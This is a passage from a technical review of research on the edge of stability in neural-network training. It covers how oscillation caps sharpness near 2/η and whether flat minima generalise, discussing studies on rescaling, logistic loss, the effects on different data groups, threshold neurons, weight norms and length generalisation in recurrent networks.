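The potential in the example also links the two weights in a way chosen to cause trouble, while the potentials in Wang and Garg's experiments treat each weight separately. The push may well have lowered the mirror sharpness in those networks. Wang and Garg derived a central flow for one steep direction, and it followed the average path at the start of the edge of stability better than the smooth flow did. But as with gradient descent, the derivation assumes that the mirror sharpness stays at 2/η, so it can't explain why the sharpness stays there.

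The averaging argument's extra term therefore appears in any method that oscillates, but whether it restores stability depends on how the method measures distance. For plain gradient descent, the term always acts to reduce the curvature that determines stability. RMSProp's step sizes also help stabilise it, and for mirror descent the direction of the effect depends on the potential. Wang and Garg suggest that a more universal mechanism may explain the edge of stability, but they don't identify one.

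## Whether capped curvature improves what a network learns

There is good evidence that oscillation holds the sharpness near 2/η, but this doesn't establish whether a network with capped sharpness generalises better (does better on new data). Cohen and colleagues treat the loss as a black box that could come from any problem. This lets them calculate the strength of the sharpness penalty, but they acknowledge that their theory doesn't show how the penalty affects learning.

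### Flat weights and good functions

The belief that flat minima generalise better predates work on the edge of stability. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) traces it to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who in 1997 defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights with roughly constant error. Rounding the weights in such a region barely changes the error, so the network can be given a short description. The argument is that such a network has less room to memorise chance details of its training data.

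Dinh and colleagues object that rescaling a network's weights can change the sharpness without changing the output. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves every output unchanged. For example, the network b·max(ax, 0) can be trained on one example, x = 1, with a target of 1. The sharpness is a² + b² = 2 when a = b = 1 and about 100 when a = 10 and b = 0.1, though the two networks give the same output for every input. Dinh and colleagues proved that this rescaling can make any minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network arbitrarily sharp, unless its Hessian is zero. Measuring flatness by the volume of the low-loss region around a minimum doesn't help, because that volume is infinite for every such minimum.

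The cap still matters despite the objection. With a target of c instead of 1, the flattest weights have a = b and a sharpness of 2c. At η = 0.1 the limit is 20, so weights that output more than 10 are unstable however they are rescaled. A cap on sharpness excludes a function when even its flattest weights are above the limit, and whether this improves what the network learns depends on which functions are excluded.

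Comparisons between trained networks haven't settled the question. *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2026) cites a large 2020 study in which sharpness measures correlated most strongly with generalisation. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues, 2025) cites later studies that found little correlation, and some in which sharper minima generalised better. On synthetic tasks, *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that both flat and sharp models could generalise perfectly.

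Flat minima can also be bad. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, studied networks with a single input and one hidden layer. For n equally spaced inputs with any labels, even random ones, they constructed weights that fit every label with confidence γ and have a sharpness of at most order

(n²γ + 1)e^(−γ)

This goes to zero as γ grows, because logistic loss is nearly flat where the network is confident. Its second derivative with respect to the output is 0.25 at an output of 0 and about 0.00005 at an output of 10. A network can therefore memorise wrong labels and still be arbitrarily flat. But earlier work had shown that with squared error, any solution that fits noisy labels exactly must be sharp for the same kind of network.

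Qiao and Wang also proved two positive results for logistic loss. Solutions whose weights are bounded in size can't overfit badly. Flat solutions that already generalise to some extent come close to the best possible error rate between the outermost regions where their predictions remain uncertain. All these results apply to any weights with low sharpness, whether or not training oscillated to reach them. They suggest that the cap matters less late in training with cross-entropy, when the network's growing confidence often takes the sharpness below 2/η anyway.

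### Which training examples gain at the edge

Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, compared training at the edge with training that had just left it. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and trucks, using full batches, squared error and η = 0.01. When the sharpness reached the limit of 200, they split the run in two. One branch kept the same learning rate and stayed at the edge. The other halved the learning rate, which raised the limit to 400 and let the sharpness climb freely for a while.

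They tracked four groups of 50 training images. The table also gives the squared cosine between each group's gradient and the steepest direction u, measured soon after the sharpness reached the limit. The squared cosine is 1 when the two vectors are parallel and 0 when they are perpendicular.

| Group | How the team chose or made it | Squared cosine with u | Branch that learned it faster |
|---|---|---|---|
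| Typical | Close to the average image of its class | 0.02 | Halved rate |
| Borderline | Similar images split evenly between the classes | 0.09 | Halved rate |
| Displaced | Typical images pushed far away from the other class | 0.68 | Edge |
| Mislabelled | Typical images with the wrong label | 0.47 | Edge |

The team made the displaced images by adding or subtracting three times the difference between the average car image and the average truck image, so some pixel values may fall outside the normal range.

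The central flow shows how a single penalty can have opposite effects on different groups. At the edge it moves the weights by −η[∇L + (α/β)∇S] per step, so the penalty changes the loss ℓₖ of group k by

−η(α/β)∇ℓₖ·∇S

The penalty therefore speeds up learning on a group if ∇ℓₖ·∇S is positive and slows it down if the product is negative. Over the whole training set, the penalty slows the fall in the loss, so if it speeds up learning on one group, it must slow learning on the rest of the set taken together.

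Kwag and colleagues argue that a group gains only if its gradient aligns with u and stays large as training continues. They tested each condition separately.

To test alignment, they displaced the images by the same distance but in random directions perpendicular to the original one. The group was just as far from its class average, but its images' gradients no longer shared a direction and largely cancelled. The alignment fell sharply, the squared length of the gradient's component along u dropped about tenfold, and most of the advantage at the edge disappeared. Distance from the class average is therefore not enough to produce the full advantage.

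To test persistence, they replaced squared error with cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks once the network classifies an example confidently. The displaced images stayed aligned with u but lost their advantage because their gradients became so small. Only the mislabelled images gained, because the network kept getting them wrong and their gradients stayed large. This control is less clean than the first, since changing the loss also changes the Hessian and the path of training.

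Alignment with u is only a stand-in for ∇ℓₖ·∇S. The lasting push is along −∇S, which was only weakly aligned with u (median squared cosine 0.05). A squared cosine also has no sign, so it can't distinguish a gain from a loss. Kwag and colleagues therefore measured the direction of ∇ℓₖ relative to ∇S directly. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the squared cosine, and the same group led on both measures at 77% of checkpoints, compared with 25% by chance.

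The same link appeared among the original images. Before the sharpness reached the limit, an image's distance from its class average had almost no correlation with the alignment of its gradient (−0.11). Once the sharpness was at the limit, the correlation was 0.39.

### What halving the learning rate isolates

The two branches share their data and all their weights up to the split, so the change in learning rate must cause any later difference. But halving the rate also slows training. If c is the factor applied to the learning rate, then after the same small number of steps the loss of group k is higher in the slower branch by about

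[(1 − c)∇ℓₖ·∇L + (α/β)∇ℓₖ·∇S]τ

where τ is the original learning rate times the number of steps. The first term is the ordinary slowdown. Kwag and colleagues remove it by comparing the branches after equal amounts of learning rate times steps, which leaves the term from the penalty.

The formula applies only for a short time after the split, because the branches later reach different places with different gradients. Bouncing also adds about ½σ²uᵀHₖu to a group's measured loss, where Hₖ is the Hessian of ℓₖ. This extra loss is probably largest for groups aligned with u, so it may hide part of their gain but is unlikely to have caused it.

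The experiment therefore shows that staying at the edge redistributes learning, and the formula gives good reason to attribute this to the penalty. But the experiment doesn't remove the penalty while keeping everything else the same. Jiang, Cohen and Li did that for a different question by deleting the penalty from the central flow, and the same test could be run here.

Learning a group of training images faster also does not necessarily mean that a network generalises better. One of the two groups learned faster consists of images with wrong labels, and learning those sooner does not obviously make a network better.

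Kwag and colleagues therefore also ran preliminary tests on new data, with the harder task of telling cats from dogs. When they displaced images by the same three times the difference between the class averages, borderline images were the furthest from their class averages and gained most at the edge. When they displaced images by ten times the difference, the displaced images gained most again.

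The test results changed in the same way. The team slightly altered 50 borderline test images to try to fool the network. The edge branch classified more of them correctly when borderline images had dominated u in training, and fewer when displaced images had dominated it. On new images displaced far from their class, the edge branch had a lower loss only when displaced images had dominated u. Each comparison comes from a single random start, so the evidence is weak, but it fits the idea that the benefit depends on which examples control the steepest direction.

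The trade-off on training images has more support. It also appeared with a convolutional network, a ResNet, momentum, and SGD with batches of 128, though in the ResNet the mislabelled images gained most. The trade-off weakened with more classes. On small ImageNet pictures with two or three classes, displaced images gained from staying at the edge of stability. With five or ten classes, every group learned faster after the learning rate was halved. Kwag and colleagues suggest that with more classes, several steep directions compete, so no group dominates any one direction.

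### A neuron that only large steps can learn

In one model, bouncing clearly produces something useful. Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2022), in *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*, studied inputs with d coordinates, all of them noisy. One coordinate, chosen at random for each example, also contains a signal whose sign gives the label. Their network is

f(x) = a₋ Σ ReLU(−xᵢ + b) + a₊ Σ ReLU(xᵢ + b)

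A negative bias b makes the neurons ignore small values, which screens out much of the noise and lets the signal through. With d = 200 and 300 training examples, b stayed near zero at learning rates below about 0.0006. Above that, b fell and accuracy on new data rose. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps was the same in every run, so the runs with larger rates had not trained for longer in total.

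To explain the jump, Ahn and colleagues reduced early training to two quantities, b and A = d(a₋ + a₊). Let g(b) be the average of ReLU(z + b) over standard normal noise z, and g′ its slope. While A is small, one step gives approximately

A → (1 − ½ηd²g²)A

b → b − ¼ηA²gg′

This is another version of the two-weight valley, with A as the position across it and b as the position along it. The curvature across the valley is ½d²g². At b = 0, g² is 1/(2π), so the bouncing starts at η = 8π/d², or 0.00063 for d = 200. The bouncing pushes b down, which lowers g, until the curvature is below the limit. At η = 10π/d², for example, b must end below −0.087. Without the bouncing, b stays within order 1/d² of zero.

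Here the network learns through the oscillation, so the result bears directly on the mechanism. The oscillation helps because, in this model, moving toward lower curvature also filters out noise. The proof covers only the two-quantity model, and the network is designed for a signal known to be in a single coordinate. Ahn and colleagues also saw biases fall while the loss oscillated in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, but that doesn't show that the falling biases improved the network.

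### Low sharpness against small weights

Lower curvature can also have a drawback, because it may come with larger weights. Matveev and colleagues trained networks by full-batch gradient descent at many learning rates, always from the same small starting weights and to the same training loss. Their basic network had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and learned from 5,000 handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 images. In runs that never reached the edge of stability, the final weights had nearly the same size and sharpness at every learning rate. In runs that did, larger learning rates lowered the final sharpness roughly as 2/η, while the size of the weights generally grew. The size rose steadily during each run while the sharpness fluctuated, so the growth wasn't a by-product of the oscillation.

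In these experiments, the smallest weights never gave the lowest error on new data, even though theories of gradient descent with small steps often credit its success to a preference for small weights. In some settings the error kept falling as the learning rate rose. In others it was lowest at an intermediate rate, most clearly for networks trained on digits with squared error.

Matveev and colleagues explain the second pattern with a model that has one training example and the loss

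½(Σ xᵢwᵢ² − y)²

When the weights fit the example exactly, the sharpness is 4Σxᵢ²wᵢ². If all the inputs xᵢ are positive, the smallest weights that fit the example use only the largest input, and those with the lowest sharpness use only the smallest input. Suppose x = (1, 2), y = 3, and the true rule is to add the inputs, so both squared weights should be 1. The table assumes that training ends at the smallest weights that satisfy the sharpness limit.

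| Learning rate η | Limit 2/η | w₁² | w₂² | Sum of squared weights | Squared distance from the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 25 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 16 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.167 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

Some pressure towards low curvature helps here, but too much hurts. Gradient descent only caps the sharpness, and η sets the cap, so η determines how strong this pressure is. In Matveev and colleagues' example, gradient descent diverged before the cap became tight enough to do serious harm, so every run at the edge of stability that converged beat the smallest-weight solution. They suggest that this is why large learning rates don't always cause visible harm in networks. In a similarly simple classification model, the flattest solution generalised better than the one with the smallest weights.

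The experiments test the cap, because the sharpness falls only in runs that reach the edge of stability. But changing the learning rate alters the whole training path, so the experiments can't show that the lower sharpness caused the change in error.

### Worse predictions on longer sequences

Kamber and Parhi found a case in which training at the edge was plainly harmful. They studied a linear recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and stores what it has read in a hidden state h:

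h → W₁h + W₂y

The network predicts the next item as W₃h. Training used full batches of sequences of 4, 8 or 16 items, and testing used sequences of 10,000. The network had 128 hidden units, enough that all minima with the lowest possible training loss give identical predictions up to the training length. These minima differ only on longer sequences, so any difference between runs must come from which minimum training selected.

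Runs with learning rates η = 0.016 and 0.017 stayed below the edge and predicted long sequences almost as well as the best possible predictor. Every run that reached the edge failed on long sequences, even though it ended at a flatter minimum. In those runs, the error either settled at a higher level or grew without limit, and larger learning rates made it worse.

The failures were linked to the size of the eigenvalues of W₁, which determine how quickly old information fades or grows in the hidden state. In the edge runs, larger learning rates led to a larger maximum size among the eigenvalues that affect the predictions. If this maximum is 1.01, a stored value grows by 17% over 16 steps but by a factor of about 10⁴³ over 10,000 steps.

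Kamber and Parhi can't yet say why a cap on sharpness should favour large eigenvalues. Rescaling W₂ and W₃ in opposite directions can make any of these minima arbitrarily sharp without changing W₁, so large eigenvalues alone don't make a minimum flat. They hypothesize that the flattest minimum available for a given maximum eigenvalue size becomes less sharp as that size grows, so a tighter cap would rule out small eigenvalues first. The experiment shows the damage in runs at the edge, but only this unproven hypothesis connects it to flatness. The result may also be specific to recurrent networks, since Anil and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger learning rates helped transformers with longer inputs.
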